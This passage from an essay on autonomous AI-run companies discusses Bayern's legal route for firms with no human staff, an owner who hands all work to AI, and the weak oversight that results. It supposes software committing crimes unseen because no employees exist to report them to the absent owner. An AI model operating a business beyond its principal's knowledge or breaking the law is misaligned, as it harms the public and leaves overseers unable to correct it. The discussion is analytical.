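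Owners, customers and the state are still present in every case. Human customers could disappear only if automated companies did enough business with each other. The state charters companies, enforces contracts and issues permits, and Mona needed permission even to put tables outside.

Owners will probably be the last people left in a company, because Bayern's route requires the founder to give up both control and profit, and few people would do that with a successful business. Those who might do so include criminals who want no connection to the company, enthusiasts for autonomous software, and anyone who could arrange to receive the money another way. An owner who leaves the work to AI and keeps the profit has an incentive to remain the owner, and Pion is for such people.

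A firm with AI staff and an absent human owner is therefore the nearer case, and it may not behave very differently from a firm with no people. In a reply on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Bayern pointed out that his arrangement would need only one cooperating person. She could remain the company's sole member and sign a contract that stopped her from changing its instructions. Even without such a contract, she might never check what the software was doing.

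She would still have more reason than software to prevent a crime, since a court could fine or imprison her. She could also shut the company down. But first she would have to learn about the crime, and she would have no employees to tell her.
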